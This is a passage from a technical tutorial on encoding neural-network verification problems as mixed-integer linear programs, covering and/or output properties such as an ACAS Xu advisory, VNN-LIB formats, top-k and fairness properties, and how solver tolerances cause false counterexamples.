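The single program was 3.3 to 6.5 times faster across all nine networks. It reached the time limit on 39 of 399 problems, while at least one of the separate programs reached it on 121. On most networks, the single program also proved robustness for larger perturbations. For the network with layers of 300 and 200 units, the average perturbation was 5.45, compared with 1.60 for the separate programs, but for the smallest network it was 7.23 with both methods.

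Some of this advantage may come from how Kim and Luedtke ran the separate programs. Because of the fixed 400-second limit, the solver could not spend time left over from easy rivals on difficult ones. They describe running the solver on every rival and do not mention stopping at the first counterexample or removing rivals that could not win beforehand. Running the nine programs in parallel could also have shortened the waiting time, if enough processor cores were free.

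The result also doesn't apply to the plain selector encoding, which has a much weaker relaxation and was not part of the comparison. For a ReLU network, the same copies would work with the constraint 0 ≤ v_k ≤ u·s_k, where u contains the upper bounds of the last hidden units, but Kim and Luedtke tested only binarized networks. Comparable tests on ReLU networks are scarce. When the margin bounds rule out all but two or three rival classes, separate queries with shared bounds are probably the safer choice, since they need no selectors and start from the tightest relaxation.

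Even with the better objective, most of the looseness in these programs came from the hidden layers. Kim and Luedtke also derived constraints for the hidden units, one layer at a time. Some fix a unit's output, and others rule out combinations of outputs for two units. Adding them to the single program reduced the average time over 445 problems from 212 to 25.5 seconds, and the average number of search nodes from about 9,200 to 7.

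## Output properties that combine "and" and "or"

Misclassification is an "or" of inequalities, one for each rival class. Other properties nest "and" and "or" more deeply, and verifying them requires a systematic way to negate them and turn the result into constraints. A MILP can encode any "and"/"or" combination of conditions as long as each condition is a linear inequality on the outputs.

### An aircraft advisory, from statement to constraints

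ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its neural networks, a standard test case in verification, score five advisories: clear of conflict (C), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) and strong right (SR). Brix and colleagues describe a property requiring that neither strong turn has the lowest score in any of a given set of encounters. The constraints depend only on which score is lowest, so they are the same whether a low score is good or bad.

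The property requires some other advisory to score below SL, and some other advisory to score below SR:

(C < SL or WL < SL or WR < SL) and (C < SR or WL < SR or WR < SR).

The formula does not need to compare SL with SR, because if SR is the only score below SL, then SR is the lowest score and the second bracket fails anyway.

To negate the formula, the encoder swaps "and" with "or" and reverses each inequality:

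(SL ≤ C and SL ≤ WL and SL ≤ WR) or (SR ≤ C and SR ≤ WL and SR ≤ WR).

Each bracket describes a polyhedron, a region bounded by linear inequalities, so the unsafe set is a union of two polyhedra. One binary variable s chooses between them:

- SL ≤ C + M1(1 − s), SL ≤ WL + M2(1 − s), SL ≤ WR + M3(1 − s)
- SR ≤ C + M4·s, SR ≤ WL + M5·s, SR ≤ WR + M6·s

Here M1 is an upper bound on SL − C, and the other constants are the corresponding bounds for their inequalities. If an input gives C = 0.3, WL = 0.1, WR = 0.4, SL = 0.05 and SR = 0.2, the first three constraints hold with s = 1 and the input is a counterexample. With s = 0, the constraints would not all hold, because SR is above WL. Alternatively, the verifier can solve two programs, each with three of the inequalities and no extra binary variable.

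### Formulas with many alternatives

The unsafe set is always a union of polyhedra, but there can be very many of them. Suppose a network produces ten redundant estimates of a quantity, and at least one has to stay within its allowed range. The property fails when all ten are outside their ranges, and each can be too low or too high. Choosing "low" or "high" for each estimate gives 2^10 = 1,024 polyhedra, although the formula contains only 20 inequalities, and 20 estimates would give over a million.

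Selectors attached to the parts of the formula avoid listing the polyhedra. After negation, the encoder works from the outside in, starting with a value of 1 for the whole formula:

- All parts of an "and" share the selector of the "and" itself.
- Each part of an "or" gets its own selector, and these sum to the selector of the "or".
- An inequality g(y) ≥ 0 with selector s becomes g(y) ≥ −M(1 − s), where −M is a lower bound on g.

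If the selectors satisfy these rules, every selected "or" has one selected part and every selected "and" has all its parts selected. All the selected inequalities hold, so the formula is true. Conversely, if the formula is true, the encoder can select one true part of each "or" it reaches and set the remaining selectors to 0.

The encoding needs at most one selector for each part of the formula, so the number of selectors grows at most linearly with the number of parts. The ten estimates need 20 selectors, or ten binary variables if the encoder replaces one selector in each pair with 1 minus the other.

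This saving can weaken the relaxation. Suppose an output y lies between 0 and 4 and the unsafe condition is "y ≥ 2, and either y ≤ 1 or y ≥ 3". An encoder that lists the polyhedra finds that the first is empty and keeps only y ≥ 3. The selector version has the constraints y ≤ 1 + 3(1 − s) and y ≥ 3 − 3s, and at y = 2 any s between 1/3 and 2/3 satisfies both. The relaxation therefore allows every y from 2 to 4 until the solver branches on s. An encoder can list the polyhedra for small parts of a formula, drop the empty ones, and use selectors for the rest.

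### Making the property one output of the network

Bunel and colleagues use added layers instead of selectors on a formula. If each condition has the form g_i(y) > 0, then

- "g_1 > 0 or g_2 > 0" is the same as max(g_1, g_2) > 0
- "g_1 > 0 and g_2 > 0" is the same as min(g_1, g_2) > 0

A minimum is a maximum with the signs reversed, min(g_1, g_2) = −max(−g_1, −g_2), so a verifier that supports linear layers and max-pooling can compute both. Repeating these steps from the innermost brackets outwards turns any formula into a single output that is positive exactly when the property holds. The verifier then minimizes this output over the input box. For the ACAS Xu property, the output is

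p = min(max(SL − C, SL − WL, SL − WR), max(SR − C, SR − WL, SR − WR)).

With the scores above, the first maximum is −0.05 and the second is 0.1, so p = −0.05 and the property fails.

This form checks a property with several alternatives in one run, whereas Reluplex had used separate queries. The minimum shows whether the property holds and by how much, though the amount depends on how the inequalities are scaled. Multiplying one of them by 10 leaves the sign of p unchanged but can change its size.

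Encoding the two maxima and the minimum of the ACAS Xu property like ordinary pooling units takes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 selectors, or five binary variables after substitution. The direct constraints need only one binary variable. The difference disappears if the encoder accounts for the objective. Because the solver minimizes p, each maximum needs only lower bounds, which are linear constraints, and only the minimum needs a binary variable. An "or" in the property becomes an "and" in its negation, so it needs no binary variable.

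### A version with two ReLUs

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, also reduce a formula to one output, but with ReLUs. Their example is the condition "y2 > y1 or y2 > y3", for which they add

- t1 = max(y2 − y1, 0)
- t2 = max(y2 − y3, 0)
- z = t1 + t2

Neither t1 nor t2 can be negative, so z is positive exactly when at least one of them is positive, meaning that at least one of the two inequalities holds. In their notation, this condition describes a counterexample, not the desired property.

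Elboher and colleagues need a single output because their method merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If the smaller network's output never exceeds the threshold, neither does the original's. With several outputs joined by "or", "never lower" would not have a clear meaning. They say that the number of neurons added to produce the single output is usually negligible compared with the size of the network.

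In a MILP, the two ReLUs need two binary variables if both are unstable, while direct selectors need one. With K alternatives, the numbers are K and K − 1, so the count hardly matters and the relaxation matters more. For example, if both differences are bounded between −2 and 2 and both equal −1.5, the input is safe, but the relaxed ReLUs can each output 0.25. This makes z = 0.5, so the point remains a possible counterexample in the relaxation. Relaxed selectors can also be at most 0.25 each, but they have to sum to 1, so they exclude the point. If the two differences can vary independently, the selectors exclude half of the region where both are negative, while the ReLUs exclude almost none of it.

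The ReLU version also has a problem with ties. Since z is never negative, z ≥ 0 always holds, so the encoder has to require z ≥ δ for some small positive δ. This leaves the same kind of gap in a proof as requiring a margin of at least δ. Bunel and colleagues' maximum avoids this because it is negative when all the alternatives fail.

### The VNN-LIB format

The current version of VNN-LIB is 2.0, which Daggitt announced in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (2025) in December of that year. A file declares the network's inputs and outputs and then lists assertions that a counterexample has to satisfy. With the advisories in the order C, WL, WR, SL, SR, the negated ACAS Xu property looks like this:

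```
(declare-network acas
  (declare-input X float32 [1,5])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1,5]))

(assert (or
  (and (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,3] Y[0,2]))
  (and (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,0]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,1]) (<= Y[0,4] Y[0,2]))))
```

Further assertions bound the inputs. All assertions must hold at once, so separate assertions are joined by an implicit "and".

The grammar in *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) lets users nest "and" and "or" to any depth but has no "not". The lack of "not" does not limit what users can express, because the grammar also includes the opposite of every comparison. The grammar also lets users multiply outputs together, which a MILP cannot encode exactly.

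Version 1.0 had no formal grammar, and according to Roy and colleagues, different verifiers came to accept incompatible variants. Version 2.0 defines subsets of the language and a standard command for listing what a verifier supports. The VNN-LIB project collects these lists in a searchable database. Both versions were in use during the transition, and VNN-COMP, the annual competition, listed both as benchmark formats in the programme of a January 2026 tutorial.

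### How verifiers process an "or"

Some verifiers do not accept "or" in a property. The documentation of Vehicle, a tool that translates high-level specifications into verifier queries, describes this as a common limitation (*Verifying a specification*). Such a verifier needs either one query per polyhedron or a network with added layers.

Kaulen and colleagues report that specifications in the 2025 competition were an "or" of "and"s, for both inputs and outputs. The ACAS Xu property and ordinary robustness already have this form. The property with ten redundant estimates would have to list all 1,024 polyhedra. An "or" over inputs lets one specification cover several boxes.

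Tools handle the list differently depending on how they compute bounds. CORA, NNV and PyRAT, three of the tools in that competition, enclose the set of outputs that the network can reach. They can check one enclosure against every polyhedron, and they prove the property if the enclosure intersects none of them. The linear bound propagation in α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2025 and 2026, instead bounds linear expressions of the outputs. It can bound many expressions at once, so an "or" of nine margins adds little computation to a single bounding step.

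An "and" is harder to handle with this kind of bound. The verifier could rule out the first ACAS Xu polyhedron by showing that one of its three inequalities fails everywhere, for example that WL is always below SL. But the polyhedron may be unreachable without any single inequality failing everywhere, if WL is below SL for some inputs and C is below SL for the others. Bounding the three differences separately then can't rule out the polyhedron until the verifier splits the problem. Splitting the input box is practical for ACAS Xu networks because they have only five inputs. An LP relaxation imposes all three inequalities together and can sometimes rule out the polyhedron without a split.

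### Staying among the top k classes

Classifiers with many classes are often judged by whether the correct class is among the k highest scores. This property fails when at least k rivals score at least as high as the correct class. With m_j as the margin of rival j and −M_j as its lower bound, the encoding is

- m_j ≥ −M_j(1 − s_j) for every rival j
- the selectors s_j sum to k

The encoding of top-k robustness differs from that of ordinary robustness only in that the selectors sum to k instead of 1. A union of polyhedra would need one polyhedron for every group of k rivals. For a classifier with 100 classes and k = 5, that is about 71.5 million polyhedra, while the encoding with selectors needs 99 binary variables.

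The relaxation gets tighter as k grows. If all K rivals have the same constant M, setting each selector to k/K requires every margin to be at least −M(1 − k/K). In the earlier example with nine rivals and M = 6, increasing k from 1 to 3 raises this limit from −5.33 to −4.

Bounds on the margins can also settle the property before any search. If they show that fewer than k rivals can match the correct class's score, the correct class stays in the top k. With k = 5, the verifier can leave up to four rivals unresolved and still prove the property. A top-5 guarantee is therefore easier to prove than a top-1 guarantee on the same box, because the top-1 guarantee needs a search if even one rival is unresolved.

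### Ratios of softmax probabilities

A user may want the correct class to be not just the most likely but, say, at least twice as likely as any other. Softmax gives class i the probability e^(f_i) divided by the sum of such terms over all classes. In the ratio of two probabilities the sum cancels:

p_c / p_j = e^(f_c − f_j).

The ratio is at least α exactly when f_c − f_j ≥ ln α. Cheng and colleagues used this conversion in their 2017 work on MILP verification. A factor of 2 becomes a logit gap of about 0.693, and a factor of 10 becomes a gap of about 2.303. The negation is again an "or" over the rivals, with m_j ≥ −ln α in place of m_j ≥ 0, so it needs no more binary variables than ordinary robustness. Since ln α is usually irrational, the encoder should round the required gap up, for example to 0.6932 for a factor of 2, so that a proof covers the exact ratio.

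A minimum probability is harder to encode because the softmax sum no longer cancels. For the correct class to have a probability of at least 0.9, the terms e^(f_j − f_c) must add up to at most 1/9 over all rivals, which is not a linear condition. Linear constraints can only give sufficient or necessary conditions for it. With nine rivals, a gap f_c − f_j of at least ln 81 ≈ 4.39 to each of them guarantees 0.9, while the probability falls short if any gap is below ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If the smallest gap is between these values, whether the probability reaches 0.9 depends on the other logits.

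### Two copies that must agree on the class

Some properties compare two runs of a network, or two different networks. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of fairness, which requires that two loan applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender get the same decision. Another example is requiring a smaller network that replaces a large one to predict the same class on every input in a given set.

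The MILP contains both copies, with constraints that link their inputs. For fairness, these constraints require the non-sensitive features to be equal and allow the sensitive ones to differ. A counterexample is a pair of inputs for which the first copy predicts class i and the second predicts a different class j. With ten classes, a separate program for each ordered pair (i, j) would mean 10 × 9 = 90 programs. If the copies are the same network and their inputs are interchangeable, 45 are enough.

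Two groups of selectors need only 20 binary variables. Let f and g be the logits of the two copies:

- f_i ≥ f_j − M(1 − s_i) for every i and every j ≠ i
- g_i ≥ g_j − M(1 − t_i) for every i and every j ≠ i
- the selectors s_i sum to 1, and so do the t_i
- s_i + t_i ≤ 1 for every i

If s_3 = 1, the first copy predicts class 3. The last line then forces t_3 = 0, so the second copy must predict a different class. In the relaxation, this line has no effect at first, because setting all 20 selectors to 1/10 easily satisfies it.

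Ties cause more trouble here than in ordinary robustness, where counting them as failures was the safe choice. Suppose two copies of the same network receive the same input, and classes 1 and 2 tie for the highest score. The constraints allow s_1 = 1 and t_2 = 1, so the solver can report that the copies predict different classes. Any network that predicts more than one class within a connected input set has such a tie somewhere, because its logits change continuously. The fairness check would therefore return a counterexample for every such network.

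Bollig's formula for agreement avoids this by comparing the whole set of classes that share the highest score. The formula is an "or" over all possible sets (1,023 for ten classes), and its negation contains strict inequalities, which a MILP cannot express. A practical alternative is to require the selected class to lead every other by some δ in both copies, which means writing f_j + δ and g_j + δ in the first two lines and increasing M to match. A proof then covers only pairs of inputs for which both predictions lead by at least δ. The same change helps when comparing two networks, because their decision boundaries rarely coincide and the networks disagree on inputs between them.

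The hidden layers usually add more computation, because the program contains every unstable ReLU twice. VNN-LIB 1.0 could describe only one network, so users had to merge the two copies into a single file first, and verifiers could not share bounds between them. In version 2.0, `equal-to` declares a second copy of the same network, and `isomorphic-to` declares a network with the same structure but different weights, such as a retrained or compressed version. These declarations let verifiers share bounds, which Roy and colleagues expect will make verification much faster.

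Even with good bounds, the relaxation allows the outputs of the two copies to differ more than the true outputs can. For example, if the same ReLU has input 0 and bounds of −1 and 1 in both copies, the true outputs are both 0, but the relaxation allows 0.5 in one copy and 0 in the other. The outputs of two identical ReLUs never differ by more than their inputs do, so if the verifier can show that the inputs differ by at most 0.1, it can limit the gap by adding −0.1 ≤ y − y′ ≤ 0.1 for the outputs y and y′. These constraints are linear and need no binary variables.

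## Solver features and numerical errors

MILP solvers compute with floating-point numbers and accept small constraint violations, whereas the encodings so far assume that every constraint holds exactly. Even a correct encoding can therefore lead to a wrong verdict. How large the violations can get depends partly on the encoding of the maximum.

### Three ways to state a maximum

An encoder can pass y = max(x1, …, xm) to a solver in three forms:

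- Big-M constraints: the encoder writes out the selector encoding, with the upper limits y ≤ x_i + M_i(1 − a_i).
- Indicator constraints: the encoder replaces each upper limit with the rule "if a_i = 1, then y ≤ x_i", which contains no constant.
- A built-in maximum: the encoder names y and its inputs, and the solver adds the selectors itself.

Fischetti and Jo encode max-pooling with indicator constraints. They warn that such constraints tend to produce very hard problems, and one of their main motivations was to find out whether solvers could solve them. But all five networks in their timing tests contain only ReLUs, so the results do not show how well the max-pooling encoding works.

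Gurobi breaks a built-in maximum down into simpler constraints. Gurobi's *Constraints* page gives a version with a slack s_j and a selector z_j for each input:

- y = x_j + s_j, with s_j ≥ 0
- the selectors z_j sum to 1
- at most one of s_j and z_j is nonzero

The last line is an SOS1 constraint, which allows at most one variable in a list to be nonzero. If the inputs are 2, 3 and 0, then y = 3 gives slacks of 1, 0 and 3, and only the second selector can be 1. If y were 3.5, every slack would be positive, so no selector could be 1. The built-in maximum also accepts a constant among its inputs, so a single constraint can encode the merged ReLU and pooling unit max(0, x1, …, x4).

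According to a reply to Yuan in *Why is using Indicator Constraints in Gurobi significantly slower than the Big-M method*, Gurobi also turns indicator constraints into SOS1 constraints. If it can then derive a reasonably small M, it replaces the SOS1 constraint with a big-M constraint. All three forms can therefore end up as big-M constraints, but the constants may differ. A constant derived only from the ranges of y and x_j is the looser of the two compared earlier, such as 3 instead of 2 for x1 in the pooling window.

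Gurobi keeps the SOS1 constraint if M would be too large. Its *PreSOS1BigM* setting controls this limit, which the solver chooses automatically by default. In Mlika Zoubeir's forum thread *How to transform a big M into an SOS constraint in Gurobi?* (2016), Tobias Achterberg of Gurobi explained that the LP relaxation then leaves out the SOS1 constraint, and the solver enforces it only by branching. For the pair s_j and z_j, the solver creates one case with s_j = 0 and another with z_j = 0.

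Omitting the big-M constraints can weaken the relaxation considerably. If four inputs each have bounds of 0 and 1 and all equal 0, the relaxed selector encoding limits y to 0.75. Without the big-M constraints, y can rise to its own upper bound of 1, or without limit if it has no upper bound.

Yuan found that a model with indicator constraints took much longer to solve than one with explicit constants of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000. The reply notes that a fair comparison needs several runs with different random seeds, and suggests that the explicit constants gave the solver bounds it could not derive from the indicators. An encoder that uses indicators or a built-in maximum should therefore give the solver bounds on every hidden variable.

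The built-in maximum has one advantage over the other forms. If Gurobi can prove that the rest of the model makes the upper limit on y unnecessary, it may drop the selectors and keep only the constraints y ≥ x_j. The user then doesn't have to work out whether a one-sided maximum is safe.

SCIP, an open-source solver, handles indicators similarly. According to Pfetsch, it rewrites "if a = 1, then y ≤ x" as y − s ≤ x with s ≥ 0, and fixes s at 0 when a = 1. By default, SCIP also adds a big-M constraint linking s and a if M is at most 10,000. It can also look for indicator constraints that cannot hold together, though not by default. For example, if a = 1 requires h ≥ 0.5 and b = 1 requires h ≤ 0.3, SCIP can add a + b ≤ 1.

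### Tighter bounds with indicator constraints

Good bounds matter even with indicator constraints, where the encoder writes no constants. Fischetti and Jo used these constraints and still gained from tightening the bounds. The solver CPLEX derives its own bounds for indicator constraints, but these can be inaccurate. Fischetti and Jo instead computed bounds layer by layer. For each ReLU, they removed all later layers and all other units in the same layer, then solved two small MILPs, each with a five-minute limit, to bound the ReLU's input from above and below.

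On a network with 54 ReLUs in five hidden layers, the tighter bounds raised the share of problems solved within 300 seconds from 24% to 98% and cut the average time from 263 to 44 seconds, not counting the time spent computing the bounds. Because the bounds covered all possible images, Fischetti and Jo could compute them once and reuse them for all 100 test problems. Larger networks, with 104 and 186 ReLUs, still took an hour or more.

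### How tolerances produce false counterexamples

By default, Gurobi accepts a constraint that is off by up to 0.000001 and a binary variable that is within 0.00001 of 0 or 1, according to Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* page. A big-M constraint multiplies the error in the binary variable by M. With M = 10,000 and a_i = 0.99999, the solver treats input i as selected, but the constraint is

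y ≤ x_i + 10,000 × 0.00001 = x_i + 0.1.

Suppose a network computes y = max(x1, x2) for inputs between 0 and 1, and the margin is y − 1.05. The true margin is at most −0.05, so the network is robust. With M = 10,000 and no separate upper bound on y, the solver can set x1 = x2 = 1, a_1 = 0.99999 and a_2 = 0.00001. These values allow y = 1.1 and a margin of 0.05, so the solver can report a false counterexample. The correct value of M for these inputs is 1, which would limit the error in y to 0.00001.

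FICO's *INDPRELINBIGM* page gives the general rule for the solver Xpress. An indicator constraint holds to within the feasibility tolerance, while its big-M version holds only to within

feasibility tolerance + M × integrality tolerance.

By default, Xpress replaces an indicator constraint with a big-M constraint only if M is at most 100. For somewhat larger values of M, it adds the big-M constraint to tighten the relaxation but keeps the indicator to check solutions. Above a second limit, it uses only the indicator. With Gurobi's default tolerances, the error at M = 100 would be about 0.001.

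### Feasibility or optimization

The solver can either search for any point with a margin of at least zero or maximize the margin. In theory, both methods give the same verdict, but Bunel and colleagues found that they behaved differently on CollisionDetection, the benchmark in which many properties only narrowly hold or fail.

Bunel and colleagues minimize their network's single output instead of maximizing it, because the output is positive when the property holds. Some of their MILP versions asked only for a point where this output was zero or less. These versions returned false counterexamples and did not solve all 500 problems, though none of the failures was a timeout. The solver had stopped at points where the output appeared to be zero. Bunel and colleagues attribute the errors to the large constants in the big-M constraints. Another version used the same constraints but minimized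 the output and stopped once it found a negative value. It solved every problem correctly.

Minimizing the output helps because it moves the solution away from the threshold of zero, where any error in the wrong direction can change the verdict. If the solver finds a point with an output of −0.3, an error of 0.001 cannot change the verdict.

The paper gives conflicting results for BlackBox, the direct Gurobi encoding mentioned earlier. The appendix comparing MILP versions reports that BlackBox minimized the output and solved every problem. Captions elsewhere in the paper report that it returned incorrect counterexamples, all for properties that were false, so a real counterexample existed each time but the solver returned a different point. The captions may describe a second version of BlackBox, also tested in the appendix, that did not minimize the output.

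Another possible explanation is that BlackBox stopped at an output only just below zero. Minimizing the output does not prevent this if the verifier accepts any negative value. It is safer to stop early only when the output is below a threshold, such as −0.001, whose magnitude exceeds the likely numerical error.

Similar errors occur in other kinds of verifier. Reluplex reported counterexamples to several properties on a set of artificial networks, although all the properties were true.

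### Reducing and catching the errors

Tighter constants reduce the error. In the earlier pooling window, the constants 2, 4 and 6 limit the effect of Gurobi's integrality tolerance to 0.00006. Tighter constants also speed up the search. On the aircraft networks, Bunel and colleagues found that the search was slower when both upper limits of a ReLU used the larger of −l and u as their constant than when each limit had its own constant.

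Lowering the tolerances is less attractive. Gurobi's *IntFeasTol* setting has a minimum of 0.000000001, and very low values can increase solving time significantly. According to AIMMS's *Feasibility* page, which describes Gurobi's options, a tolerance that is too low may also cause the opposite error, where Gurobi falsely concludes that a problem is infeasible. In verification, that would be a false proof. Gurobi instead recommends its *IntegralityFocus* setting, which makes the solver spend more effort avoiding solutions that depend on the integrality tolerance.

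Large weights can also amplify errors without any big-M constraint. In an example from Gurobi's documentation, a modeller replaces the coefficient 1,000,000 with a chain of six equations that each multiply by 10. An accepted error of 0.000001 at one end of the chain still becomes an error of 1 at the other. A deep network whose layers each enlarge their inputs has the same structure, so limiting the size of individual weights does not guarantee accurate results.

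The verifier should run the actual network on every counterexample the solver returns, whatever the settings. This takes a single forward pass. If the input lies slightly outside the box, the verifier should first move it back inside. If the network misclassifies the resulting input, the counterexample is real, even if the solver was inaccurate. Otherwise the property remains undecided, because some other input may still violate it. The verifier can then tighten the constants or bounds and search again.

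### Checking a proof

A solver can also be wrong when it reports that no counterexample exists, and this verdict can't be checked by running the network because there is no input to run it on. Gurobi's documentation gives an example using a linear program with 2,172 variables and a known optimum. Rescaling the variables does not change whether a solution exists. With rescaling factors of up to 10,000,000, the solver still found the optimum but warned of large constraint violations. With factors of up to 100,000,000, it stopped after 0.01 seconds and reported "infeasible or unbounded".

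Maximizing the margin shows how close the result is to zero. An upper bound of −0.5 leaves more room for numerical error than one of −0.000001. But the solver computes this bound in floating-point arithmetic, so even a large gap is not a strict proof.

A certificate allows a separate program to check the proof exactly. The toy network from the first section, with y1 = max(x, 0), y2 = max(x − 1, 0) and margin y1 − 2·y2 − 1.5, has a very short one:

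- If a = 1, adding y1 ≤ x, −y2 ≤ 1 − x and −y2 ≤ 0 gives y1 − 2·y2 ≤ 1, so the margin is at most −0.5.
- If a = 0, adding y1 ≤ 0 and twice −y2 ≤ 0 gives y1 − 2·y2 ≤ 0, so the margin is at most −1.5.

For larger networks, the checker takes a multiplier for each constraint from the LP solver's dual solution, converts the multipliers to fractions, and recomputes the weighted sums of the constraints exactly. If rounding leaves a small term such as 0.000001·x, the checker can bound it using the range of x. It must also confirm that the cases cover every setting of the binary variables and that every bound used as a constant is valid. Max-pooling needs no new kind of certificate, because its constraints are linear once the solver has fixed the selectors.

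*Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates*, the source of the equivalence proof for the ReLU encoding, uses certificates in exact fractions. Logic solvers such as Z3 also avoid rounding errors by calculating with exact fractions, but this can be slow. Gross and colleagues first used Z3 to check groups of classifiers against randomized attacks. It could handle only small examples, so they also developed a MILP encoding for solvers such as Gurobi. Their problem is harder than verifying ordinary robustness, so the gap between Z3 and the MILP solvers cannot be attributed to exact arithmetic alone.

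Even an exact proof describes the network as computed with real numbers. The software that runs the network rounds after each operation, which changes the logits slightly. The proof applies to that software only if the proven gap between the logits is larger than the possible rounding error.

### Support in modelling tools

Several Python packages translate trained networks into MILP constraints. OMLT and GAMSPy both include a max-pooling layer. The packages gurobi-machinelearning and PySCIPOpt-ML started with fully connected layers and simple activations such as ReLU.

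A tool that accepts only affine layers and ReLUs can still handle the other components if the user rewrites the network first. Batch normalization folds into a neighbouring affine layer, and a max-pooling unit becomes a series of pairwise comparisons. A leaky ReLU with slope α and lower input bound l becomes

leaky(v) = (1 − α)·max(v, 0) + α·(max(v − l, 0) + l).

The second ReLU replaces the shortcut in tools that do not support one, and it needs no binary variable. For α = 0.1, l = −2 and v = −2, both ReLUs output 0 and the formula gives the correct value, −0.2. Users should also compare the rewritten network with the original on a sample of inputs, since a proof about a wrongly converted network does not verify the original.
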